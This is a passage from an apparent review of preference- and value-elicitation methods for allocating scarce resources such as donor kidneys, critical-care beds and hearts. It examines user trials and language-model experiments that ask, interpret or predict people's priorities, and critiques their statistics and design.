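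No one asked the residents whether the rankings were right. The annotators and the evaluators read the same sentences, so the evaluators were more likely to favor a method based on the annotators' labels. The evaluators' agreement with the method shows that it interprets an explanation much as another reader would. If a resident's explanation was a rationalization, the method's ranking and the evaluators' judgments would both reflect it. Liscio and colleagues say that consulting the participants would be the most effective way to test the results.

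The average rankings depend heavily on the method. Leadership ranked first when the researchers used only reasons, but last or tied for last when they used only points, even though the policy under which the municipality takes the lead received the most points. The low rank is largely due to the table, in which leadership can never rank above cooperation.

Later work can inherit such errors without revealing them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value systems estimated for the survey's participants. Its method sorts people into groups and finds a shared value system for each group, within limits on how far each member will compromise. The paper reports substantially higher individual utilities than existing methods. But it measures a person's utility by how close the group's value system is to the person's estimated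 one, so the improvement is not evidence that the estimates were correct.

### Choosing whom to question

When a person's points conflict with their written reasons, the program may have misread a sentence or the person may have been inconsistent. Asking the person could settle which, but few consultations can follow up with everyone. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose a "disambiguation strategy" that starts with the people whose ranking from choices alone differs most from their ranking from reasons alone.

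They measure the gap by the Kemeny distance,

*d* = ½ Σ |*c*ⱼₖ − *m*ⱼₖ|,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of values *j* and *k*. In the choices-only ranking, *c*ⱼₖ is 1 if *j* is above *k*, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they tie, and *m*ⱼₖ is the same for the reasons-only ranking. A pair in opposite orders therefore adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds 1. With five values, the largest possible distance is 20.

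The resident who wrote twice about nature and landscape has a distance of 10. The reasons-only ranking reverses that value's position relative to cost-effectiveness and cooperation, which adds 4. The six pairs among the other values are tied in one ranking but not the other, which adds 6.

In the full procedure, a language model predicts which values each reason mentions. The program calculates both rankings for each person, selects the people whose two rankings differ most, and asks them whether their reasons were labeled correctly. It then retrains the model on the corrected labels and repeats the process. Correcting the largest conflicts first is meant to improve the estimates for everyone, including people who are never questioned.

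The researchers simulated the questioning by retrieving the annotators' labels instead of contacting residents. They began with labels for 10 per cent of the residents available for training and added 39 more residents (5 per cent) in each round. For comparison, they also tried random selection of residents and uncertainty sampling, a standard method that selects sentences for labelling where the model's predictions are least certain.

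The new strategy did not clearly beat either alternative. All three improved the model quickly and brought it close to its best performance after about 30 per cent of the reasons. At about 15 per cent, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse value rankings than the other two, but the researchers consider the difference too small to support a conclusion. Even with all the training data, the model's labels reached an F1 score of only 0.64 out of a maximum of 1. This score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds.

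One likely cause of the weak result is that the distance counts missing information as conflict. If a resident's reasons mention none of the five values, all five tie in the reasons-only ranking. If that resident's choices-only ranking has no ties, the distance is 10, the same as for the resident who wrote twice about the landscape and whose reasons contradicted the points. The average distance in the survey was 8.0, so people who had written little would often be near the front of the queue. The researchers found that their strategy tended to select people who had written fewer reasons than average, which gave the model less text to learn from.

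Counting only reversed pairs would distinguish the two residents, since one has two reversals and the other has none. People with many ties may still be worth questioning, but they should be asked for more information, not about a contradiction. The simulation replaced residents with stored labels, so it could test only how well the strategy trains a language model, not whether residents would correct a label, move their points or produce a better rationalization when asked.

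### Preferences between AI responses

Reasons can also show that a choice had little to do with values. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (October 2026) introduced Re³Culture, a dataset about the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They also examined why people prefer one AI response to another, using PRISM, an older dataset in which people rated responses from language models and commented on them in their own words.

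The sample included 200 users and 775 of their conversations, all from categories concerned with values or controversial subjects. The language model GPT-5.4 then labelled each comment with the reasons the user had stated, and could assign more than one. Users cited agreement with their values or cultural perspective as a reason for their preference in only 11.4 per cent of the comments. They cited helpfulness in 55.7 per cent, factual content in 29.5 per cent and fluent writing in 17.4 per cent.

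Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of responses into four equal groups by how much the two responses differed in the values they expressed. From the smallest difference to the largest, 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent of comments mentioned agreement with values. Users mentioned values least when the responses were most alike, but the share did not keep rising as the difference grew. One might expect it to do so if values had driven many of these preferences without users saying so.

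These figures count the reasons people wrote, which may not be what caused their preferences. A user may call a response helpful partly because it takes their side, so rationalization could hide the influence of values here, just as it could make values appear to have an influence they lacked in the energy survey. The finding is still a strong reason not to treat every preference between AI responses as support for a set of values.

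It applies less directly to allocation, because two housing policies described by the same list of attributes don't differ in how well they are written. But people can choose between policies for reasons outside the list, such as whether they trust the predictions or think the staff could carry the policy out. One of the Los Angeles policymakers preferred equal rates of housing to equal outcomes for a reason of this kind.

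### What choices and reasons reveal about priorities

Even when values determine a choice, people with different values can make the same one. Yao and colleagues give the example of two people in Singapore who considered whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said it should be a personal choice. One gave priority to educating people with facts and using resources wisely, while the other put freedom of choice first. The first person would probably have been keener than the second on an information campaign. The researchers selected such cases as illustrations and do not report how common they are.

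Written answers show which values matter to people more reliably than they show how people rank them. In Re³Culture, participants selected and ranked the values relevant to a question before writing an answer. A language model judged 95.3 per cent of the answers to be consistent with the selected values, but only 34.9 per cent to reflect their order. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answers, the model judged 84.5 per cent to be consistent and 12.5 per cent to reflect the order. The answers therefore contained some information about priorities, but most fitted either order. This is a serious problem for methods that derive a full ranking from a few sentences, and it may help explain why the two evaluators of the energy survey agreed so rarely.

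Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people for their priorities explicitly. They also found that general questions about values are a poor substitute for questions about a particular situation. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted how they would order two values in a concrete case only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The order also depended on the subject; averaged across the four countries, participants ranked conformity above self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but far below it on personal life choices. Liscio and colleagues hope that the values found in one consultation will inform similar decisions later, but these results suggest that the decisions would have to be very similar.

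For the housing official, a written reason may be most useful for deciding what to ask next. If the official chooses policy B over A and writes that the worst-off families can't wait, the reason suggests that need mattered more than equality. The system could then offer a policy G that matches B on total benefit but scores 0.1 lower on equality and 0.1 higher on need. An official who weights need more heavily than equality should prefer G. If the official prefers B, that choice conflicts with the stated reason, and the system can ask about the conflict.

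## User trials of complete elicitation tools

A complete elicitation tool asks questions, works out a person's priorities from the answers and recommends an allocation. Researchers have tested such tools for allocating three scarce medical resources: donor kidneys, critical-care beds and donor hearts. The participants were members of the public or academics, and the recommended allocations did not affect any of them.

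### From comparisons of patients to kidney matches

In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's moral judgements to break these ties.

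The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient a kidney policy should take into account. Age was the most common answer, though the instructions had given it as an example, followed by health behaviour and general health. The researchers then created eight patient profiles by combining two values for each of these three factors. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs of profiles and had to choose one patient from each pair.

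The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and used the Bradley–Terry model to give each profile a score. In their version, a profile with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The healthy young light drinker scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer in remission 0.24, and the old heavy drinker with cancer 0.003. The first two scores imply that about 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make a kidney for the first patient worth four times as much as one for the second. A large majority may choose the same patient because of a small difference that nearly everyone notices.

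Participants had never compared helping two patients with helping three, so the researchers did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. When the scores were used, though, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the effect was on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

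The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the profiles in the same order, and the results hardly changed. Tie-breaking depended almost entirely on the ranking of the profiles, so eliciting precise weights would have been wasted effort. Freedman and colleagues present the tool as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange.

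### What the pooled scores hid

Rachel Freedman criticised the pooling later the same year because an algorithm with one set of scores always favours the top profile in a tie, even though some participants had chosen other profiles over it. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), she used the same answers to estimate how weights vary across the population. Each time a patient–donor pair joins the exchange, her algorithm draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

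She scored each match by the rank of the recipient's profile in the ordering drawn for the donor's pair, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The typical average was 3.24 with her method, 3.66 with the pooled scores and 4.06 with no priorities. This comparison favours her method by construction, because the random draws that guide its matches are also used to score them. Her method also makes a patient's priority depend partly on chance.

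The objection to pooling holds regardless of that result. Each participant had compared every pair of the eight profiles, which is enough to rank them, so the researchers could have built a separate ranking for each of the 289 participants instead of pooled scores that may describe none of them.

### Critical-care beds

Vayanos and colleagues' robust method, which chooses questions to raise the worst-case utility of the eventual recommendation, did well on simulated people. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested it on real people recruited through a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined they worked in a hospital in May 2020 and were helping to decide which Covid-19 patients should get a critical-care bed.

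The researchers used British data to simulate 25 policies, each of which ranked patients by age and days spent waiting. Participants compared policies by 14 results: the life years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The software also used two measures of inequality between age groups, which the researchers hid from participants because they are hard to interpret.

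Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles in between to clear their memory and identify inattentive people. The order of the two sets was random. The software recommended a policy based on each set of answers, and in the last question the participant chose between the two policies.

Researchers can't observe a person's true weights, so the trial asked participants which recommendation was better. Both recommendations came from the same cautious rule, so the trial isolates the effect of the questions.

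The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts, nonsensical answers, very fast responses and people who said they preferred one of two identical policies. In the final question, 38 people expressed no preference, some of them because the two recommendations were the same. Of the other 155, 94 chose the policy based on the robust questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The 21 per cent advantage that Johnston and colleagues report is this difference of 33 people divided by 155. Just under half of all 193 participants preferred the robust recommendation.

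A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred, and careless final answers would tend to shrink it. But the trial compared the robust method only with random questions, so it can't show whether the method beats other careful ways of choosing questions. Participants also never ranked all 25 policies, so it's possible that neither recommendation was anyone's favourite.

Johnston and colleagues also found that 128 of the 193 people gave a unique sequence of answers to the robust questions. They take this as a sign that preferences differ enough to justify individual recommendations, but random clicking would also produce unique sequences. The questionnaire took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves less than 19 seconds for each screen of 28 numbers. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare, but the trial can't show how hospital managers with more time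 and more at stake would answer.

### Heart transplants

The most complete trial is the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, which went from pairwise comparisons to a new allocation policy. Its outcome profiles have six attributes, which the researchers chose with the help of clinical experts:

- life years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among listed patients who don't get a transplant
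- the share of listed patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

The researchers recruited participants through academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. More than half had doctorates, and only one had no degree.

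Each participant then answered ten random questions to test the weights, which predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers exactly. Twelve of the 260 answers were "too close to call", and the formula could hardly predict these because it almost never gives two profiles exactly the same score. Without them, accuracy was 80 per cent. It rose to 93.6 per cent when the researchers also accepted misses in which the chosen profile scored less than 0.1 below the other. Most of the misses were therefore on profiles with similar scores. But a tolerance like this makes any formula look more accurate, so the stricter figures are a better guide to how well the weights predict choices.

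Some of the remaining error may come from the participants rather than the formula. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, people sometimes changed their answers to close comparisons. Repeating a few questions would have shown how much of the error came from the participants.

### Language models as rival predictors

Participants could explain their choices in writing, and 13 of the 26 did so at least once. A language model might infer from these explanations that someone had a threshold or a strict priority, which a weighted sum can't represent. Zilberstein and colleagues tested this with three methods. In the first, the model was given a participant's earlier choices and explanations and predicted the ten test answers. In the second, it was also given the participant's weights and the answers those weights predicted. The third used the weights alone when the two profiles' scores differed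 by more than 0.1, and the second method otherwise.

| Language model | Choices and explanations | With the weights added | Only for close comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The weights alone predicted 82.3 per cent of these participants' answers. The last column of the table is the most informative because the third method can differ from the weights only on close comparisons. A person's stated reasons should help most on those comparisons, but the language models did worse on them than the formula did.

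The results support linear utilities as a predictive model for this task less strongly than Zilberstein and colleagues conclude. The best language model result was only four correct predictions behind the linear formula on 130 test answers, and two of the three language models are small. The prompts also described each difference as a share of the attribute's range, which makes it easier to add differences up than to spot a threshold. A language model's failure to find a non-linear rule in someone's explanations doesn't show that the person has none. A better test would compare the linear formula with one that allows curves or thresholds, fitted to the same answers.

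### Averaging the participants

To get a single objective, the researchers averaged the weights of all 26 participants, which again raises the problem of pooling. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses averaging in a population of two groups, each of whose members share the same preferences. Even when everyone reports their preferences truthfully, the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grows as the two groups' preferences differ more.

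The heart participants did disagree about how much weight to give transplants for hard-to-match patients. The average weight was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because weights can't be negative, a spread that wide means that at least one person gave this attribute about a third of the total weight or more, while most gave it very little. A policy based on the average serves that person poorly. A tool that advises a single decision-maker should use that decision-maker's own weights. The study collected individual weights but didn't produce a policy from any one person's.

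### The optimised policy

The researchers next looked for a policy that scores well under the average weights. Using American records of donors and patients from January to March 2019, they computed the best allocation possible with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested its policy in a simulation of the following nine months.

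The table compares it with the current policy, with a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and with the best allocation possible in hindsight.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
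| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The optimised policy's score is 95% of the hindsight score, and the current policy's is 66%. Zilberstein and colleagues describe the optimised policy as significantly better aligned with human values.

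The ratio is a narrower measure because its scores come from the participants' own elicited weights. The researchers built the new policy to maximise that formula, whereas the designers of the current policy had never seen it. A tool that had learned the wrong weights could still find a policy that scored 0.95 by them. The evidence that the weights represent anyone's values is that they predicted 75.8 per cent of answers, but that figure is for individuals' weights, not the average.

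The size of the ratio also depends on where each scale starts. Every policy in the table gets about 0.21 points for waiting-list survival, because the scale starts at 50 per cent and survival is always around 87. Suppose the scale started at the current policy's 87.3 per cent and each percentage point counted for as much as before. The ratios would then be about 0.90 and 0.39, although neither the policies nor anyone's preferences would have changed. Differences between scores don't have this problem. The optimised policy achieves

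(0.441 − 0.308)/(0.466 − 0.308) = 0.84,

or 84 per cent of the possible improvement on the current policy.

By the same measure, the greedy rule achieves 77 per cent without any elicitation. About nine-tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current one comes from life years, which the greedy rule also produces. The elicited weights changed the balance between life years and access to transplants. Compared with the greedy rule, the optimised policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per donor but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients. Many people would welcome that trade-off, but it is a much smaller gain than one would expect from the gap between 0.66 and 0.95.

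The case against the current policy is fairly robust to errors in the weights. The optimised policy does better on five of the six outcomes and worse only on distance. If the other weights kept their proportions, distance would need more than half the total weight before the current policy scored higher. So the use of academics as participants matters little for this comparison, although surgeons or patients might balance life years and equity differently.

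Whether the simulation is right matters much more. The life years are estimates from statistical models, and the policies that chose patients by those estimates were also scored on them. Such policies tend to pick patients whose estimates are too high, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Officials would also want to know how life years could more than double without reducing survival on the waiting list, given that the current policy puts the most urgent patients first.

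The participants never saw the optimised policy's results. Showing them the table's columns without labels and asking which they preferred would have been a direct test, like the final question in the critical-care trial, and closer to the actual decision than the elicitation was. The study's questions covered 5 to 22 life years and 50 to 100 per cent survival, so participants never considered a profile with as few life years as the current policy delivers. Applying the weights to real policies therefore assumes that people weigh small, realistic differences as they weighed the large, hypothetical ones in the study.

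### Presenting a comparison

The software in the heart study works with numbers from 0 to 1, but participants see years, percentages and miles. Natural units are necessary because hardly anyone could say what a tenth of the range of waiting-list survival is worth. The screen also converts rates into yearly totals and shows the difference between the two profiles in its own column, so people do not have to subtract in their heads. But totals can distort a comparison. In the sample question, a difference of 49 miles per heart also appears as 171,157 miles a year, next to a difference of 692 deaths. Distance still received the lowest average weight, so the large number did not obviously sway people. None of the three trials compared formats, so the case for a difference column rests on common sense.

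The order of presentation is easier to control. Freedman and colleagues swapped the positions of the two patients for half their participants, and Johnston and colleagues randomised which policy appeared on the left. In the critical-care trial, neither the side of the screen nor which set of questions came first had a statistically significant effect.

The order of the attributes may also affect the weights. In the heart study's sample question, life years are in the top row, followed by waiting-list survival, the overall transplant rate and, at the bottom, distance. The average weights follow almost exactly the same order. This may be because the designers listed the most important outcomes first. But if every participant saw the rows in that order, some of the weight on life years could come from being in the top row. Shuffling the rows between participants would be an easy way to test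 this.

### A button for close calls

The kidney study forced a choice every time, while the other two trials let people decline to choose. Participants in the critical-care trial said they were indifferent in 9 per cent of their answers, and more than half never did. In the heart study's test questions, about 5 per cent of answers were "too close to call". Both figures are far below the 30 per cent of coin flips in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiment. The cases differed, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but "flip a coin" settles who gets the kidney, whereas "too close to call" may feel like a failure to answer.

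In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of six ways of giving feedback on text summaries or photographs, all of which included an "I don't know" option. People who had to rank a list without ties chose "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could rank items as equal. People are therefore still indifferent when an interface gives them no way to record it, and they may express it through whatever option is available. This is a reason for an allocation tool to offer a tie, and perhaps a separate answer for people who feel unable to judge.

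Ou and colleagues recommend replacing pairs with longer lists in which people can also show how far apart the items are. Ranking a list took longer per screen than choosing between two items, but no longer per item. That may not carry over to allocation, because people can take in a photograph at a glance, whereas a list of four heart-transplant profiles would contain 24 numbers even without totals or differences. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a study of feedback for training AI systems, ten expert users rated a pairwise interface easier to use than one for comparing groups. Pairs remain the safer choice for options as complicated as allocation policies.

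### How many questions, and who leaves

The kidney participants answered 28 questions about patients with three features each and took seven minutes on average. The critical-care participants answered 21 questions about policies with 14 results each. Both groups were paid for finishing. Participants in the heart study had to answer about 50 questions, including the test questions, and 22 of the 48 who began gave up. The researchers excluded those 22 from the analysis.

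Those who left had answered 8.3 questions on average, and many left before a conventional survey would have ended, so the survey's length can't fully explain why they left. They may have found the tables too hard to read, objected to the trade-offs or just been curious about the study. If people who struggled with the comparisons were more likely to leave, the accuracy figures describe the participants best suited to the tool. An official whose job includes choosing a policy has more reason to persist, but may also have less patience for hypothetical profiles.

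A tool can reduce the burden on users by asking only the questions the decision requires. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) argues that a system should stop when further questions are no longer worth the user's effort. The heart study's tool stops when the weights reach a fixed precision, which took 74 questions for one participant. The critical-care tool stops after ten questions. Its designers computed the next question in advance for nearly 30,000 possible sequences of answers so that users would not have to wait for it.

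The two tools also differ in how they can help someone who stops early. Eight answers are too few to determine six weights to the heart study's standard, but they rule out many possible weights, and a method based on worst-case utility or regret can make a recommendation from those that remain. It could also show the person how much they might lose by stopping then.

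## Experiments with language models that ask, interpret or predict

The tools in those trials asked every question in a fixed format. A language model can ask in ordinary words, follow up on an unexpected answer and turn a paragraph of explanation into a list of priorities. Researchers have tested models on questioning people, choosing actions that suit someone's recorded priorities, and predicting what people will choose. A model that does one of these well may do another badly, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

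### Asking questions

The idea of having a language model ask the questions goes back to 2023, when Belinda Li and three colleagues introduced Generative Active Task Elicitation, a framework in which a model talks with users in free-form language to infer what they want it to do. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025).

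The researchers started with complete written profiles of people's tastes in films and ranked the items in each profile from general to specific. A large model wrote a question for every item. The researchers then deleted the items one by one, most specific first, until the profile was empty. They paired each partial profile with the question that would restore the item just deleted. A smaller model trained on these pairs learned to ask first about genre and era, then about directors and visual style, and finally about details such as special effects. After each answer, the program adds the question and answer to the profile, and the model uses the updated profile to generate its next question.

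To test the model, the researchers had it ask a simulated user up to ten questions. The simulated user was a second language model that looked up its answers in the hidden profile. They scored the recovered profile from 0 to 1 by how much of its wording matched the hidden one. Training raised this score from 0.40 to 0.68. Both models had been trained on the same generated questions, which could have made them unusually compatible, but training the questioner also improved the score with a simulated user that had not been trained on those questions.

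Matching words is a weak test of a profile that someone will use to make decisions. Asking general questions before specific ones may also suit films better than allocation. A housing official would first be asked something like "Does equality matter more to you than total benefit?", which has no clear answer until someone states the amounts at stake.

### Updating a picture of the user

A written profile records what the user has said, but not how confident the system should be about the user's other preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) represent that uncertainty with probabilities. Their method, CAPE, first learns from the complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to go together. One version sorts people into types and, after each answer, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the user belongs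 to each type.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of housing officials put total benefit first and 40 per cent put need first. When asked whether the worst-off should wait longer so that more people can get a home, 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second say yes. If a new official says no, the probability that this official puts need first rises from 40 per cent to

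(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 70 per cent.

The answer also changes the system's predictions about questions it has not asked. If 60 per cent of need-first officials and 20 per cent of benefit-first officials want to reserve flats for large families, the chance that this official wants to do so rises from 36 to 48 per cent. CAPE can choose its next question by expected information gain, which here measures how much the answer should reveal about the user's type.

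Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, common-sense and social problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. Each user cared about only two to four of the available style features, such as an answer's tone or its use of examples. After five questions, the system predicted the user's whole profile. GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer to suit the predicted profile and graded it against the true one. A score of 0 means the answer was no better than one written without any information about the user, and 100 means it was as good as one written with the full profile.

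| Method | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |
| Average profile of earlier users | 0 | 75.5 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3 |

CAPE clearly beat both language models, although its statistical part has only about 12,000 parameters and theirs have 8 billion. The reinforcement-learning model tended to settle on a fixed list of questions and, on the mathematical problems, asked every user the same ones. Asking no questions and assuming that the user is average scored within about five points of CAPE, so most of CAPE's advantage over the language models came from information about what people in general prefer. Choosing each question based on earlier answers, rather than at random, saved only about one question.

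Borrowing from other people's profiles is risky when the system should follow one person's values. An official who puts need first but opposes reserved flats would get a profile that partly describes their colleagues. The method also needs a large collection of complete profiles from similar people, which will be hard to find for a post that only a few people hold. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would have noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences, none of which their test includes. They also cite a benchmark in which 29 per cent of language models' attempts to elicit preferences made the final answer worse than a generic one.

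### Choosing actions from stated values

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, built a program that works out which action suits a person's recorded priorities, and tested it on people. The program uses six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness.

To ground the program, the researchers had GPT-4 write household scenarios with possible actions and score each action on each value from −1 (strong conflict) to 1 (strong support). Four reviewers removed unrealistic or badly scored examples, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict such scores for new scenarios.

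Users rate the importance of each value from 0 to 1. The program assumes that people avoid the ends of a scale, so it stretches each rating *p* to

*p*′ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*p* − 0.5))).

The program first stretches the ratings, so that 0.7 becomes 0.88 and 0.3 becomes 0.12. It then adjusts the action scores for the person's ratings and for how relevant each value is to the scenario. Finally, it compares every pair of actions on every value, weights each result by the stretched rating, and ranks the actions by their average advantage over the others. Someone who rates fairness at 0.7 and happiness at 0.3 may mean that fairness matters a little more than twice as much, but the stretching makes the program treat it as more than seven times as important.

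Forty people rated the six values, tried three practice questions and could revise their ratings afterwards. They then ranked the possible actions in 11 new scenarios. Luo and colleagues gave each person's ratings to their program and several language models, and compared the predicted rankings with the participants' own. The similarity score in the table measures how much the top parts of the two rankings overlap.

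| Method | Similarity of rankings | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot without the person's ratings | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The last row is good evidence that the ratings were useful, because removing them made the predictions much worse. The advantage over GPT-5 is less certain for first choices, where the reported spread is about four points on each figure.

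The trial used profiles measured from real people, which is rare in this area. However, participants were told to let their stated values guide their rankings. The trial therefore tested whether the program applies a set of ratings as people do when they try to follow them, which is easier than predicting their choices without that instruction. Even so, the program got more than half of the first choices wrong, possibly because participants judged the actions differently from GPT-4, for instance by considering an action unfair when GPT-4 had not classified it that way.

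### Steering models in medical triage

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested whether instructions can make a model decide like a person with a particular trait. They wrote 62 scenarios about triage, which means deciding whom to treat first. The six traits were fairness, risk aversion, utilitarianism (helping the most people), moral desert (favouring patients who behaved well), continuing care (staying with current patients) and protocol focus (following the rules). The researchers labelled the choices in each scenario as showing a high or low level of a trait. In the prompt, they described the trait and told the model which level to follow.

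They improved the results by also using the opposite instruction. To make a model act with high fairness, the program collected five answers under a high-fairness prompt and five under a low-fairness prompt. Each high-fairness answer counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each low-fairness answer counted as a vote against. With this method, Llama 2 13B, released in 2023, chose the intended option 83 per cent of the time for high levels and 86 per cent for low ones, compared with 80 and 76 per cent with the prompt alone. The smaller Falcon 7B hardly responded to the instructions.

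*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such methods and applies it to the same scenarios. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A model without special instructions treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When told to give great weight to moral desert, it treated the other person first. The table gives the percentage of intended choices for three of the traits and the average for all six. The first four models followed a prompt. Kaleido is a model built to judge which values are relevant to an option and whether the option supports them.

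| Model | Fairness | Risk aversion | Utilitarianism | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.0 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.7 | 87.5 | 64.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3 | 62.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Kaleido-XXL | 50.0 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 |

A model that ignored the instructions would score about 50, because it would give the same answer for the high and low levels, and one of the two would be right. Kaleido had the best average but did no better on fairness than such a model would. Only six scenarios tested fairness, so the gap between the best and worst models on that trait is four answers out of 12. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more reliably.

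A harder problem is that the labels depend on how one interprets a trait. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant has six casualties. The medic can give three a high chance of survival and three a low one, or give all six a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues label the first option as risk-averse. If the chances are 90 and 10 per cent in the first option and 50 per cent for everyone in the second, both options save three people on average. If the patients' fates are also independent, the number of survivors varies less under the first option, with a standard deviation of 0.7 people instead of 1.2. But the second option leaves nobody with a very poor chance, so two people who both dislike risk could disagree about which option avoids it.

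In both studies, the researchers assigned the target levels rather than measuring a real decision-maker's profile, and they judged success by their own labels, one trait at a time. Real decisions often set several traits against each other. In another scenario, a paramedic has just loaded an armed robber into the only ambulance when a shop clerk whom the robber shot turns up, equally injured. Continuing care favours the robber and moral desert favours the clerk, while under Hu and colleagues' definition of fairness, what either of them did is irrelevant. A paramedic who cares about all three needs relative weights, which labels of "high" and "low" do not provide. Ravichandran and colleagues say it is unclear whether a system could easily infer these traits for different users.

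### Predicting choices between patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested language models on 14 of the patient comparisons from McElfresh and colleagues' study. In nine, the patients differed in only one feature (age, drinking or number of dependents), and the other five required a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times, which roughly matches the 60 people who were forced to choose in the original study.

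The models usually agreed with most people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed with them more about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, while most people preferred those with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred patients with more dependents when nothing else differed, but their choices differed from people's when age or drinking varied too. Testing one feature at a time would have missed this, because these three models agreed with people that having more dependents should favor a patient, but not about how much it should count.

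The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Among people, 17.3 per cent of answers went against the majority. For the models, between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of answers differed from the model's own usual choice. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they had the option to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and increased how often they expressed indecision, but they still didn't reproduce the human pattern of uncertainty.

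The lack of variation is a fault in a model meant to represent the public, which should reflect the disagreement among 60 people that the 17.3 per cent measures. A model of one official, however, should vary only as much as that official does. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, individuals almost always repeated their answers to obvious comparisons but sometimes changed them on divisive ones. A model that gives the same answer every time would imitate one person fairly well on the obvious comparisons but vary too little on the divisive ones. The models in the kidney study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

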